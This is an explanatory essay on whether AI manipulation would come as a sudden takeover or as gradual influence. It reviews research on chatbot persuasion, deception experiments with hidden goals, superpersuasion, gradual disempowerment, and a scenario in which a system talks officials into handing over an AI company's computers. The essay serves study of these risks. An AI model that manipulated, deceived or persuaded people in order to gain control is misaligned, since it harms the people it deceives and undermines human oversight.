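# Would AI manipulation come as a sudden takeover or as gradual, ordinary influence?

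## The question and the terms it needs

AI manipulation occurs when an artificial intelligence system changes what people believe or do by deceiving them or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement. Research on the subject draws on older work about propaganda, advertising and political campaigns. It became a field of its own once chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text) could hold separate conversations with millions of people. Those who expect such systems to change human opinion disagree about how strong the influence will be and how quickly it will arrive.

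On one view, the danger is a sudden takeover. An AI system, or a small group of people using one, targets a few people whose decisions matter, for example a minister, the security chief of an AI company and two members of its board. The system writes to them every day, records what each of them fears and wants, and within six weeks persuades all four to take steps they would previously have refused. The company hands over access to its computers before any of them discusses the messages with the others.

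On the other view, AI influence grows gradually, without a sudden takeover. Over ten years, people get used to asking an assistant which school, doctor or candidate to choose. Feeds select what they read, and advertisers pay for mentions in the assistant's answers. Each of these shifts opinion a little, and nobody could name the conversation that changed their mind. By the end of the decade, much of what people in a country believe has reached them through a handful of systems.

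Burtell and Woodside (2023) offered some support for both views in *Artificial Influence*. They warned that a system able to address millions of people directly could change mass opinion quickly, because it would not have to wait for one convert to persuade the next. They also imagined a chatbot built as a romantic partner. When its user asks about dinner, it names a restaurant that has paid for the mention. After a televised debate, it asks what the user thought and steers the conversation towards doubts about one of the candidates.

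### Speed and strength

The takeover is both fast and very effective, the decade of nudges both slow and weak, and argument about AI manipulation often proceeds as if these were the only two packages on offer. But speed and strength can come apart. Speed is a matter of how long the change takes. Strength is a matter of how far the influence moves each person it touches. Invented examples for all four combinations:

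| | Crude (small effect on each person) | Highly effective (large effect on each person) |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | Two days before a close election, automated accounts spread a clumsy forged recording of one candidate. Few voters believe it, but there is no time to correct it. | Within weeks, a system talks a handful of officials into giving up control of something important. |
| **Gradual** | For ten years, feeds and adverts each nudge opinion slightly in directions that suit whoever pays. | Someone confides in a companion chatbot every evening, and after several years follows its advice on almost everything. |

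The takeover story usually depends on *superpersuasion*, persuasive ability far beyond that of the best humans, while the gradual story depends on *accumulative risk*, harm that builds up from many events too small to alarm anyone. Evidence about how strongly AI persuades people does little to establish how widely or quickly its influence will spread, and vice versa. For example, a study could find that a chatbot changes people's views a lot in a ten-minute conversation without showing whether, or when, most voters will have such a conversation.

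### What could be sudden

Someone who predicts a sudden change may mean a jump in what AI systems can do, in how many people use them, or in what happens as a result, and these jumps may not happen together.

A jump in capability would mean that one generation of models persuades far better than the last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of evidence on AI risks, cites a study that points to slower change, in which persuasiveness rose by around 1.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. That figure covers only the gains from more computing power. According to the same report, developers can also make a finished model more persuasive by training it further on feedback about whether it convinced people.

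Use has grown much faster. Weekly users of OpenAI's ChatGPT rose from 200 million to 700 million in a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The system could therefore influence more than three times as many people, whether or not it had become more persuasive.

Consequences can be abrupt even when capability grows gradually, because many human institutions work by thresholds. Suppose 48 per cent of voters support a proposal and steady influence adds half a point a year. The proposal would lose a vote in each of the next three years, tie in the fourth and pass in the fifth, even though support rose by the same amount each year. Similarly, if a system is slightly too weak to convince an official with a veto, it achieves nothing, but a small improvement can get its operator everything they wanted. Campaigns also have a reason to move their budgets within one season once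 a chatbot becomes slightly cheaper per vote than television advertising.

A gradual build-up of trust can also lead to a sudden change in influence, even if the AI becomes no more capable. An assistant may spend years gaining hundreds of millions of users who trust it on recipes and tax forms. Its owner, or someone who gains control of it, can then change its instructions overnight, and so change how it influences all of them.

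Conversely, a laboratory could train a highly persuasive model that changes very little for a long time, because few people talk to it or because those who do check its claims with friends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that manipulation risks could rise sharply through training and users' dependence, or level off because of real-world complications. The report also has a chapter on loss of control, which means scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. These scenarios differ in how quickly they unfold, the chapter notes, but a slow one can end as badly as a fast one.

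### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Researchers who study AI influence mostly agree on a nested set of terms, though they disagree about the exact boundaries. *Influence* is the broadest term and includes threats and force. *Persuasion*, as used from here on, means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, add that the person must in principle be able to resist, which separates persuasion from coercion.

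Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion means giving people relevant facts and sound reasons and letting them weigh these. *Manipulation* means deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement, often without their noticing. *Deception* is manipulation that plants false beliefs. For example, a salesman deceives his customer if he lies about having a second buyer. He may also manipulate her without saying anything untrue, by playing on her loneliness.

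The categories depend on how the influence works, not on how large its effect is. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), therefore counts an attempt at manipulation as a harm in itself, even when it fails, because it tries to get round the person's reasoning. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Under the first approach, a strong effect need not be manipulative. A chatbot could in theory win a national argument with accurate statistics, and people might still object to one system having so much influence.

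Two disagreements about the definitions matter later, and the first is whether persuasion requires intent. Persuasion between humans normally involves someone who means to persuade, but Burtell and Woodside drop that requirement for AI. In their example, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, whose task was to check a conversational model called LaMDA for discriminatory language, came to believe in 2022 that it was sentient and said so publicly. Google had no wish to convince him of this. A definition that required intent would exclude this case, along with much of the influence an agreeable assistant might have on its users by accident.

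The other disagreement concerns secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) emphasises exploiting biases or misrepresenting information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. A chatbot that carries a party's logo and frightens voters with exaggerated crime stories manipulates them under the second definition. It is doubtful that it does so under the first, because everyone knows what the party wants.

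### Why experiments measure persuasion in general

Most experiments record whether people changed their minds. They seldom establish whether fair or unfair means caused the change, because this is hard to determine. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about his body. If the client joins a gym, nobody can tell whether the evidence or the shaming persuaded him. Jones and Bergen point to the selective use of facts, which can mislead even when every sentence is true.

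The two are hard to sort reliably. When two members of Smith's team separately labelled the tactics in 100 chatbot replies, their agreement scores were between about 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When a language model did the same task, its agreement with the human labels was close to 0.

Akbulut and colleagues gave two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro the same hidden goal, but explicitly instructed only one to use manipulative tactics. In conversations about public policy, 30.3 per cent of that version's replies contained at least one manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8 per cent of the other's. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on participants' policy views, though the explicitly instructed version had a larger effect on some measures in finance and health. The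 researchers call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because a changed answer may be due as much to ordinary argument as to manipulation. Such experiments therefore measure how much people's views changed, but usually provide very little evidence of how much of the change was due to manipulation.

### Reading a percentage-point effect

In the usual experiment, researchers divide people at random into groups and ask them how much they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100. If the *control group*, which receives no persuasion, averages 50 and the group that has talked to a chatbot averages 58, the effect is 8 percentage points. Researchers include a control group because opinions also change for other reasons, such as when people reconsider a question they are asked twice or the news changes in between.

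Some studies depart from this pattern in ways that change what their results mean. Smith and colleagues subtract each person's rating before the conversation from their rating afterwards. Both of their groups talked to the same manipulative chatbot, but one group saw on-screen warnings, so comparing the groups measures the effect of the warnings and does not isolate the chatbot's effect compared with no conversation. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the comparison group read cards that also favoured one side, so the results measure the advantage of a conversation over static text.

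An average shift of 8 points also doesn't measure how many people changed sides. In a group of a hundred, the average rises by 8 if everyone moves up 8 points, or if ten people go from 10 to 90 and the other ninety don't move. Even when everyone moves up 8 points, whether they change sides depends on where they started. Going from 30 to 38 leaves them on the same side, while going from 46 to 54 takes them just past the midpoint of 50. Akbulut and colleagues therefore count people whose existing view grew stronger (from 60 to 90, for instance) separately from those who crossed the midpoint.

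Some researchers report a different quantity in the same unit. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested whether a chatbot could win support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower university fees that American states charge their own residents. They counted each participant as a supporter or not. Their effect of about 13 points means that the share of supporters was about 13 points higher in the group the chatbot tried to persuade than in the group that watched an unrelated video. This is closer to a count of converts, but it is a net figure and includes people who had been undecided.

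### Strength, reach and durability

The same experiment asked participants again five weeks later, and about 5 of the 13 points remained. *Durability* is how much of an effect remains after weeks or months. *Strength* is the effect on a person who is exposed, and *reach* is the number of people a message or system engages and how often. Together, the three determine the total amount of influence.

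Chen and colleagues build on an older idea in political science, that a message must reach people before they can accept it, and they criticize most research on AI persuasion for looking only at acceptance. Their chatbot was quite persuasive in the laboratory, but nearly all of that potential effect was lost outside it because so few people would talk to the chatbot. They placed an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to chat with a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, only 73, fewer than one in a hundred, had a conversation of at least two messages. If an advertisement with that response rate reached 130 million American adults, it would start about 1.1 million conversations, and with a lasting effect of 5 points these would yield some 57,000 votes.

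Even 57,000 may be too high, because the calculation assumes that a conversation at home works as well as one in a paid survey. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an unskippable video advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would remain outside it. The median answer was 14 per cent, and the answers ranged from 1 to 60. If the median also held for chatbots, which nobody has shown, the total would fall to about 8,000.

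Different scenarios need different amounts of reach, strength and durability. A takeover through four officials needs hardly any reach, and the effect on them has to last only until they sign, but it must be enormously strong. Small shifts through feeds and assistants need vast reach, and they must either last or be constantly repeated, since effects that fade within a month don't accumulate on their own.

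Simple multiplication also stops working when conversations are repeated. El-Sayed and colleagues expect long relationships with a chatbot to allow persuasion in small, sometimes unnoticeable steps, so the hundredth conversation might have more effect than the first. The listener might instead grow bored or wary. Jones and Bergen observe that when both sides of an argument use the same tools, their effects may cancel out, leaving the result of a vote much the same even though every voter received a great deal of persuasion.

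## Arguments that influence will be gradual and mostly ordinary

Whether competing persuaders cancel out depends partly on whether people's defences improve as fast as the tools. In *Persuasion Tools*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, Kokotajlo (2020) forecast that AI persuasion tools would improve slowly, without sudden jumps, and that defences would nearly keep up. He therefore expected the balance to shift only moderately, causing some decline in what he calls collective epistemology, meaning how well a society works out together what is true.

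Most of the tools Kokotajlo had in mind are ordinary. Campaigns already test several versions of a message to see which works best, and recommendation systems already select much of the news people see. He expected these tools to improve, and thought chatbots and "coaches" might also be used. A coach is a program that reads someone's past conversations with a person and advises them on how to persuade that person. For example, a fundraiser might give it ten years of emails with a donor and learn that she responds to stories about individual children and ignores statistics. The donor never talks to the AI. Kokotajlo thought a coach would matter a great deal even if it made requests only 30 per cent more likely to succeed. For the fundraiser, that could mean 13 donations from every hundred letters instead of 10.

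Kokotajlo says less about the defences. People grow wary of tricks they have met before, and search engines, Wikipedia and searchable records of old conversations make claims easier to check. One reader objected that only two defences would work in the long run: AI systems that can tell a correct argument from a merely persuasive one, and refusing to listen to anyone outside a trusted circle. Kokotajlo mostly agreed about the long run but hoped people would find other defences in the meantime. His forecast is less reassuring because it relies on defences he could only partly describe.

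Kokotajlo thought even a moderate decline in society's reasoning would be serious, because a society that reasons badly is worse at noticing and solving its other problems, including the risks of AI. It would also be more prone to revolution, terrorism and war. He put the chance at about 5 per cent that persuasion tools matter more than AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He had not ruled out more extreme outcomes, and he gave several reasons why the tools might improve faster than the defences. He later predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, but the rise did not happen, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

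### Ideologies as competing species

Kokotajlo compares ideologies with species to explain how small effects on individuals could add up to the society-wide changes he forecasts. Ideologies spread from person to person, much as organisms spread by reproducing. Some suit only one profession or region, others are found almost everywhere, and some are dying out. Many hold a steady share of the population until conditions change, and Kokotajlo thinks persuasion tools could be such a change. Believers would use these tools to convert outsiders and to prevent doubt among themselves, which would make their ideology spread more easily and be harder to leave.

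Many people might ask a machine to make them more faithful to what they already believe, even if few would ask it to convert them to something they find repugnant. A religious man might have a chatbot answer his doubts every evening, and an activist might have one explain why the latest criticism of her movement is wrong. Kokotajlo thinks that if enough people did this, even effects of a few percentage points would have a big impact on society.

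He also suggests that a tool would be a big deal if it raised the rate at which a group's ideas replicate by 10 per cent. The arithmetic supports this if the advantage lasts. Suppose two movements start with 1,000 members each, and in every round of recruitment one stays the same size while the other grows by 10 per cent. No single round would look dramatic, but the second movement would be 1.95 times the size of the first after seven rounds and 2.59 times after ten, when it would have 72 per cent of the combined membership.

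How fast this happens depends on the length of a round. Ten rounds take ten weeks if a round is the week it takes a slogan to pass from one group of friends to the next, but about 250 years if a round is the generation it takes parents to raise their children in a religion. The calculation assumes that the rival never catches up. If the rival movement gets the same tool after three rounds, the ratio stops growing at about 1.33. The advantage may also shrink by itself, because the people who are easiest to recruit tend to join first.

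Kokotajlo accepts that equal access to the tools might leave the overall balance unchanged, but he doubts that access would be equal. Large movements have more money and data to build good tools with, and the tools improve with use. He therefore thinks the likely result is a "rapid transition" to fewer and more powerful ideologies, with fewer splits within each. This seems to conflict with his forecast of slow progress, though they could both be right if a small lead in the tools compounds into a large lead in members. He does not say how many years that would take.

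One reader pointed out that the number of ideologies might stay about the same while each became "stickier", so that people would rarely change their minds and few sources would be credible to all sides. Kokotajlo accepted this and thought he might have been wrong to emphasise the number. Another reader argued that the most naturally appealing ideas have probably spread already, so better persuasion would mostly reinforce familiar values and be unlikely to produce bizarre new ones. Kokotajlo replied that technology may change which ideas are appealing faster than ideas can spread and settle. Nobody in the exchange had data on this. The species model shows how a small advantage could compound, but it is no evidence that any real tool provides a lasting one.

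### Why strangers should be hard to manipulate

Another argument for modest effects, made by Barnes (2021) in *Risks from AI persuasion*, is that evolution should have left people few easy weaknesses to exploit. Early humans who could manipulate others would have gained food, mates and allies at the expense of those who fell for it, so natural selection would have favoured both skill at manipulation and resistance to it. If some phrase or tone of voice reliably made people give strangers what they wanted, it would have been so useful to manipulators and so harmful to everyone else that resistance would probably have evolved.

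Barnes, an AI safety researcher, claims only that a short conversation with someone untrusted should not easily change a person's important actions, not that people are hard to manipulate in general. A stranger might talk a man into trying a new brand of coffee or saying that he agrees about a distant war, but is much less likely to talk him into signing over his house. Barnes also separates beliefs that guide what people do from those they profess mainly to show which group they belong to. Beliefs of the second kind are probably easier to change, but changing them matters less.

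Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), which Kokotajlo recommended on the subject. Mercier argues that people would have stopped listening to one another if listening had generally harmed them, so they evolved what he calls open vigilance. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, weigh the reasons given, and keep track of who has been competent and well-meaning. He argues that people become more stubborn when they are exhausted or confused, and points to how few prisoners of war converted under attempts at brainwashing in Korea. He therefore rejects the arms-race view that people are gullible by default and added defences later, which implies that exhaustion or confusion should make them easier to persuade. In his account, propaganda and advertising mostly fail, or work mostly on people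 already inclined to agree.

Barnes found further evidence for this view, though it varies in quality. She found no clear example of an easy way to influence large numbers of people. Only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. The American secret services had little success developing extreme forms of manipulation in a programme called MKUltra, but she suspects that it was badly run, so its failure is weak evidence. A review of propaganda and misinformation research included several measurable effects, mostly small, such as one or two points of vote share. But people in those studies often saw only a few minutes of the material a week, so the results are little help in predicting what hours a day would do.

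The evolutionary argument also does not cover new conditions. People evolved a taste for sugar when it was scarce, and that taste does little to protect them now that sugar is plentiful. Similarly, early humans met persuaders who got tired, had other people to see and could ruin their reputations by lying. A chatbot does not need sleep, and the same system can make a different promise to each of a million people who never compare what they were told. Evolved defences may still work against chatbots, but the argument cannot show that they do, because nothing like a chatbot existed when those defences evolved.

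### Time with the listener

Barnes thinks the main limit on existing persuasion is personal interaction time. A canvasser who spends ten minutes at each door can talk to six people an hour and may never see any of them again. Friends and partners have far more time, and probably far more influence. A couple who talk for two hours a day talk for 730 hours a year, which equals 4,380 visits from the canvasser. No campaign could afford to have a human talk to every voter for that long.

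AI removes this limit, so it could have a large effect without being more persuasive than an ordinary person. Barnes suggests the right comparison may be an opinionated and charismatic spouse. The evolutionary argument offers little reassurance here, because the companion or assistant is no longer a stranger. It has earned the user's trust over months, perhaps by giving correct train times and responding kindly when the user talked about a divorce.

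This kind of influence is gradual almost by definition, because people have to adopt such systems, keep using them and come to rely on them. Barnes expected this to take several years, and concluded that such influence matters mainly if AI progress is slow enough to allow that much time. If systems capable of long-term strategic planning arrive first, their pursuit of power becomes the main danger, and persuasion is only one way they might pursue it.

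Barnes turned these ideas into definitions that someone could in principle test. Each describes what a system would have to achieve with about half of its users.

| | What happens to about half of users | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | They know that the AI may be lying and can fake videos and images. After talking to it for as long as they like, they trust it more than other sources, at least for the next few days. | 15% |
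| Moderately competent persuasion: companion | After some months they have an emotional bond with it. It affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would, and its operator fully controls which opinions it conveys. | 30% |
| Moderately competent persuasion: assistant | It has proved reliable on everyday matters they can check, so they trust it above their friends on matters they can't. They let it filter their news and find it hard to switch to another product. | 30% |

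Even the first definition requires only that the user get into the habit of trusting one source, not that they adopt any particular belief. But Barnes notes that this could be enough for lasting control, because the effect of each conversation only has to last until the user comes back for the next. If someone came back every three days, for example, a system that regained their trust each time would keep it all year.

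The probabilities are Barnes's estimates of how likely each kind of system is to be technically possible at least a year before AI can carry out long-term strategic plans, given about $100 million of dedicated effort beyond general progress. They don't cover how likely anyone is to build such a system or how many people would use it. She gave highly competent persuasion 15 per cent, and the remaining 85 per cent includes the chance that it becomes possible only a few months before strategic AI. Barnes called these "very made-up numbers" and expected to change them a lot with more thought.

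Barnes also estimated that persuasion is perhaps a tenth as large a threat as standard alignment failure, in which AI systems seek power in pursuit of goals that people never intended. That estimate covers only persuasion as a separate problem. She thought that about a quarter of catastrophes resembling alignment failure would also involve persuasion on the scale of a whole society, and that almost all would involve some deception. If, for illustration, the chance of an alignment catastrophe were 10 per cent, persuasion as a separate threat would add about 1 percentage point, but large-scale persuasion would also play a part in 2.5 of the original 10 points. People can therefore cite her estimates to argue either that persuasion is a minor threat or that it is an important part of alignment failure.

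In a note at the top of her report, Barnes says she now thinks it focuses too much on whether dangerous persuasion will come before strategic AI. The greater risk may be that developers solve alignment in the narrow sense that systems do what they are asked, but people still lose some of their ability to reflect on what they value. This harm would be slow, and it could happen without an AI system resisting human control or an owner using it maliciously.

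In Barnes's middle scenario for the following five and ten years, companies improve assistants largely by using customers' reactions. On contentious subjects, customers give the best ratings to assistants that supply strong arguments for what they already think and weak versions of the other side, so assistants learn to do that. Barnes expected this to happen without anyone planning to change people's opinions. After ten years, about 1 per cent of people have given money to a small AI-run cult or regularly talk to its chatbot. Everyone else is somewhat more polarised, and authoritarian governments control their populations more effectively.

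### A scenario without companions

A commenter on Barnes's report praised it but said it emphasised chatbots with personalities too much and more ordinary dangers too little. The commenter was apparently Kokotajlo, since the reply uses his names for the tools and his picture of ideologies competing for territory. He did not expect even "moderately competent persuasion" within five years. He thought recommendation systems and tools for analysing audiences deserved more attention because they already existed and were having large effects.

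His alternative requires no new kind of technology. In it, AI makes censorship about a hundred times cheaper, because one human censor with good software can do work that once took hundreds or thousands of people. Journalists, speechwriters, officials and the designers of recommendation systems also use AI to fit their material to its audience, which doubles its effect. As an illustration, he supposed that in 2020 each weekly hour of content promoting some ideology moved a person 2 percentile points towards it, and that by 2025 the latest tools would raise this to 4. If the effect simply added up, someone at the 50th percentile of the political spectrum who watched five hours a week would end at the 70th instead of the 60th.

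Nobody in this scenario falls in love with a machine or believes anything outlandish, but the reply still calls such a world "really dangerous" because propaganda pushes people towards an ideology while censorship removes what might have pulled them back. Movements with access to the tools would gain ground and become more dogmatic and stable. But the 2 points and the doubling are both assumptions. The writer admitted that he had no well-developed model and asked for research that would track the cost of censorship and the effectiveness of propaganda over time. If the true starting effect were a tenth of a point, doubling it would move the same viewer one point instead of half a point, which would hardly matter.

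Cheaper censorship may be the stronger part of the scenario, since it does not depend on people becoming easier to persuade. Even the vigilant citizens Mercier describes cannot check a claim against evidence that censors have removed. A government that could previously afford to read one message in a thousand could read one in ten at the same cost, though it would still have to decide what to delete, and people might find other ways to talk.

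### From capability to use

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a more general reason to expect gradual change. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, and describes several stages between a discovery and its effects on society. Researchers invent a method, and companies turn it into products reliable enough for particular jobs. People and firms then decide whether to use these products, and learn how. Finally, organisations, laws and habits change to take advantage of them. Factory owners, for example, gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors, and took decades to learn to rearrange whole factories around the new source of power.

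A party that wanted to campaign by chatbot would have to go through the same stages. Someone has to build a canvassing system that does not invent policies or insult voters. A campaign manager with a television budget and a reputation to lose has to be willing to try it, perhaps in one district. The party then has to find out whether the system won any votes, and may have to wait years for the next comparable election to use what it learned, even if better models are released in the meantime.

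There has already been much less of this delay with general-purpose chatbots. People use them on phones they already own, without training or an employer's permission. The company behind such a chatbot can also send a more persuasive version to its hundreds of millions of users almost at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that counting users exaggerates how far a technology has spread. They cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, though it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. This is a good reply to someone who expects a sudden jump in productivity, but it works less well for persuasion, because influence need not take much time. A woman might use an assistant for ten minutes a week and spend one of them asking which party would lower her rent. Measuring how far AI influence has spread would require knowing how often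 people ask such questions and whether they act on the answers.

Chatbots still have to go through the stages of gaining people's attention and trust. Hardly anyone responded to Chen and colleagues' advertisement for a political chatbot, for example. The slow-diffusion argument therefore applies well to a party or foreign government that has to find an audience for its own chatbot, but much less well to a company that already has an audience, or to someone who gains control of that company's product.

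Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This fits the evolutionary argument. If they are right, rapid delivery would mostly spread persuasion about as strong as what people already face. Their prediction does not address cases where people cannot tell what is in their interests, which is common when choosing a pension or a government.

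### How slow change could end in catastrophe

Several writers dispute that gradual influence is a safe alternative to a takeover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative risk is a build-up of small harms that weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived makes it collapse. She lists manipulation among these harms, along with surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption.

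A breakdown can look sudden even when the conditions for it took decades to develop. Suppose that over twenty years most people in a country come to distrust its election results, half the local newspapers close, and supporters of the two main parties start getting their news from different AI assistants. Then a cyberattack cuts off power during a disputed count. Twenty years earlier, officials could have explained the delay on the radio and most listeners would have believed them. Now each side's assistant gives a different explanation, and crowds go out to defend the result they were promised. The breakdown takes a week, and someone who looked only at that week would call it sudden.

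In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose power gradually, without a sudden takeover. Economies, governments and cultures, they argue, serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make and enjoy it. This gives people leverage, for example through strikes, votes and what they choose to buy. If AI takes over most of this work, institutions will need people less and have less reason to respond to them. No AI system has to plan this outcome, and each step towards it, such as replacing a clerk or letting an AI assistant draft a regulation, may look sensible at the time.

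Manipulation is only one part of this argument, but it is important because people who lose influence in one area can lose it in others as a result. A firm that grows rich from automated labour can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which weakens voters' ability to get it regulated. AI companions and AI-made entertainment can change what people want. Consumers and voters may then still choose freely, in the sense that nobody stops them, while their choices do less and less to keep institutions serving their interests.

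Both arguments describe how a catastrophe could happen without establishing how likely it is. The path Kulveit and colleagues describe depends on AI replacing human work almost everywhere. If firms and states still need people for something essential, those people keep some bargaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this need to continue because they think much human work will consist of directing and supervising AI. Kasirzadeh's account depends on the harms reinforcing one another faster than societies repair them, but societies have often recovered from periods of severe distrust.

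### Could people notice and correct it?

That record of recovery supports an obvious objection. If a harm takes twenty years to build up, people have twenty years to notice it and act. Barnes gives this some support, because her observations suggest that people are more likely to raise a false alarm than to overlook a real harm. She observes that the influence of Facebook and Twitter on elections caused a great deal of outrage even though the effect was probably small, and she expected similar outrage at AI persuasion. She also thinks most past worries about a decline in public reasoning were mistaken.

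But raising an alarm is easier than checking whether it is right. Suppose that assistants shift support for some policy by half a point a year. The difference between two polls of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so the shift would take almost nine years to exceed it. Pollsters who combined many surveys would see the trend sooner, but they would still have to show that assistants had caused it, which would be very hard once nearly everyone used one. The experiments described earlier solve this problem with a control group, which a whole country doesn't have. A long series of false alarms would also make people less likely to believe a true one.

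Correcting manipulation also depends on the abilities it might damage. If assistants gradually distort how people judge evidence, voters, journalists and regulators may all be using the same assistants to decide whether there is a problem. Barnes thinks there is probably a point of no return, after which those who control persuasive systems could turn any effort to guarantee truthful AI to their own advantage. Changes in values may be even harder to undo because, as one of Kokotajlo's readers remarked, people who have come to hold different values will have no interest in changing them back.

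Even people who see the harm may be unable to stop it alone. A company that makes its assistant less flattering may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a party that gives up targeted messages may lose to a rival that keeps them. Governments can solve such problems by setting the same rules for everyone, as many have done for advertising and campaign spending, but whether they act in time depends on how visible the harm is. In Barnes's middle scenario, governments ban chatbots that recruit people into conspiracy theories or ask them for money, and shut down the large ones while small ones keep appearing. Nobody in that scenario makes a serious effort to change the assistants that tell everyone what they want to hear, which have no obvious victims.

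The objection is therefore strongest where harm is easy to see and trace to someone, and where those who must respond do not depend on the system that caused it. By the same reasoning, Barnes wants developers to build assistants that track the truth, and wants people to adopt and trust them, before persuasive systems become powerful. People who already have a reliable assistant can use it as a filter against later attempts at manipulation, but anyone who has to choose one afterwards may well ask a manipulative assistant which to choose.

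## Arguments that manipulation could become powerful quickly

Building the truthful assistants Barnes wants could take years, and some writers doubt there will be that much time. Their arguments differ in how persuasive an AI system would have to be.

### Degrees of superpersuasion

| Degree | What the system can do | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-plus | It succeeds slightly more often than the best human persuaders. | It raises 11 donations where a top fundraiser raises 10. |
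| Charismatic | It moves some people as far as history's most persuasive leaders moved their followers. | An accountant leaves her job for a cause she had not heard of a year ago. |
| Charismatic at scale | It does the same to a great many people at once, with a different approach for each. | Millions join one movement, each for reasons that fit their own life. |
| Hypnotic | It gets people to do some things they would never normally do, by means they cannot explain. | A careful bank manager opens the vault for a voice on the telephone. |
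| Near-total control | It can produce any action a human body is capable of. | A listener hears a noise and picks up an axe. |

Expert-plus systems may already exist, since research described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462* found that AI persuades people by text more reliably than human experts do. But such systems hardly count as superpersuasive. Charismatic persuasion is about the limit of human ability, and only a few people have achieved it, with some audiences and at particular moments.

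Nobody has shown that the hypnotic degree or near-total control is possible. Scientists have triggered seizures in rats by shining light on brain cells they had made sensitive to it, so an outside signal can produce a specific state in a brain. But they had to alter the cells and expose the brain first, and a seizure is much cruder than walking across a room to pick something up. A chatbot can use only words, sounds and pictures. Most arguments for rapid change do not depend on such extreme influence.

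### Why the tools might improve quickly

Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve gradually, but he also listed reasons why they might improve faster. One is that human persuaders leave many strategies unused because they are too complicated to get right without practice on thousands of similar people. He imagines a tool designed to win support for machine rights. It gets people to reject the idea that they live in a computer simulation, then challenges them to justify their prejudice against conscious machines. Most become flustered, so it responds sympathetically and changes the subject. When it argues for machine rights a week later, half of them go along with it, compared with a tenth of people it has not prepared. Kokotajlo made these numbers up, but the example shows why a human would be unlikely to find such a strategy. Each step looks pointless by itself, and nobody has enough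 conversations to discover that the sequence works.

Measuring beliefs has also become cheaper. To train a system towards a goal, developers need to score its attempts. Finding out what people believe used to mean paying for a survey, but language models can now estimate someone's ideology from what they write, so a developer could train a chatbot to change that estimate.

A chatbot would also get feedback much faster than a human persuader. Suppose one opening line wins over 10 per cent of listeners and another wins over 11 per cent. It takes about 30,000 conversations to find out reliably which is better. A full-time canvasser who talks to six people an hour would need more than two years, while a chatbot with a million conversations a day would need less than an hour. Past propagandists had to rely on slow and unclear signs of success, which gave people time to learn to recognise their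 methods.

Kokotajlo also suggests there may be an *overhang*, a stock of possible improvements that nobody has yet made, so that progress is rapid once someone starts. He gives the example of drugs that make people more suggestible. Looking for them is expensive, immoral and likely to fail, which may be why few besides the organisers of MKUltra have tried. But the search gets cheaper as technology advances, and someone may eventually think it worth the risk. Companies might similarly avoid building highly persuasive software for fear of a scandal, until one goes ahead and its success attracts richer competitors. The tools would then improve suddenly without any scientific breakthrough.

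An overhang of easy, unused improvements in persuasion would be the most direct reason to expect a jump, but there is little evidence that this overhang exists. Advertisers and political parties have spent heavily on persuasion for a century, so they may already have found most of the easy improvements. There is better evidence for the effects of easy measurement and fast feedback, but these help most with tasks that a system can repeat many times and that give a quick result, such as asking for donations. They might make a chatbot better than any human fundraiser, and perhaps able to charm many people at once. They help less with persuading a security chief to hand over a company's computers, because the system wouldn't have a million earlier attempts to learn from. If winning the chief's trust takes six months, so does learning whether an attempt worked. Skill at raising money might carry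 over to such cases, but nobody has shown that it does.

### An adult and a child

People find it hard to imagine being persuaded by something much more intelligent than they are. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares it to an adult talking a child into something bad for the child. The adult knows more, reasons better, understands the child's feelings and may be willing to ignore ethical limits. For example, most adults could get a five-year-old to swap a gold coin for a bigger, shinier one made of tin. If an AI had a similar advantage over adults, it could be at least charismatic and perhaps hypnotic.

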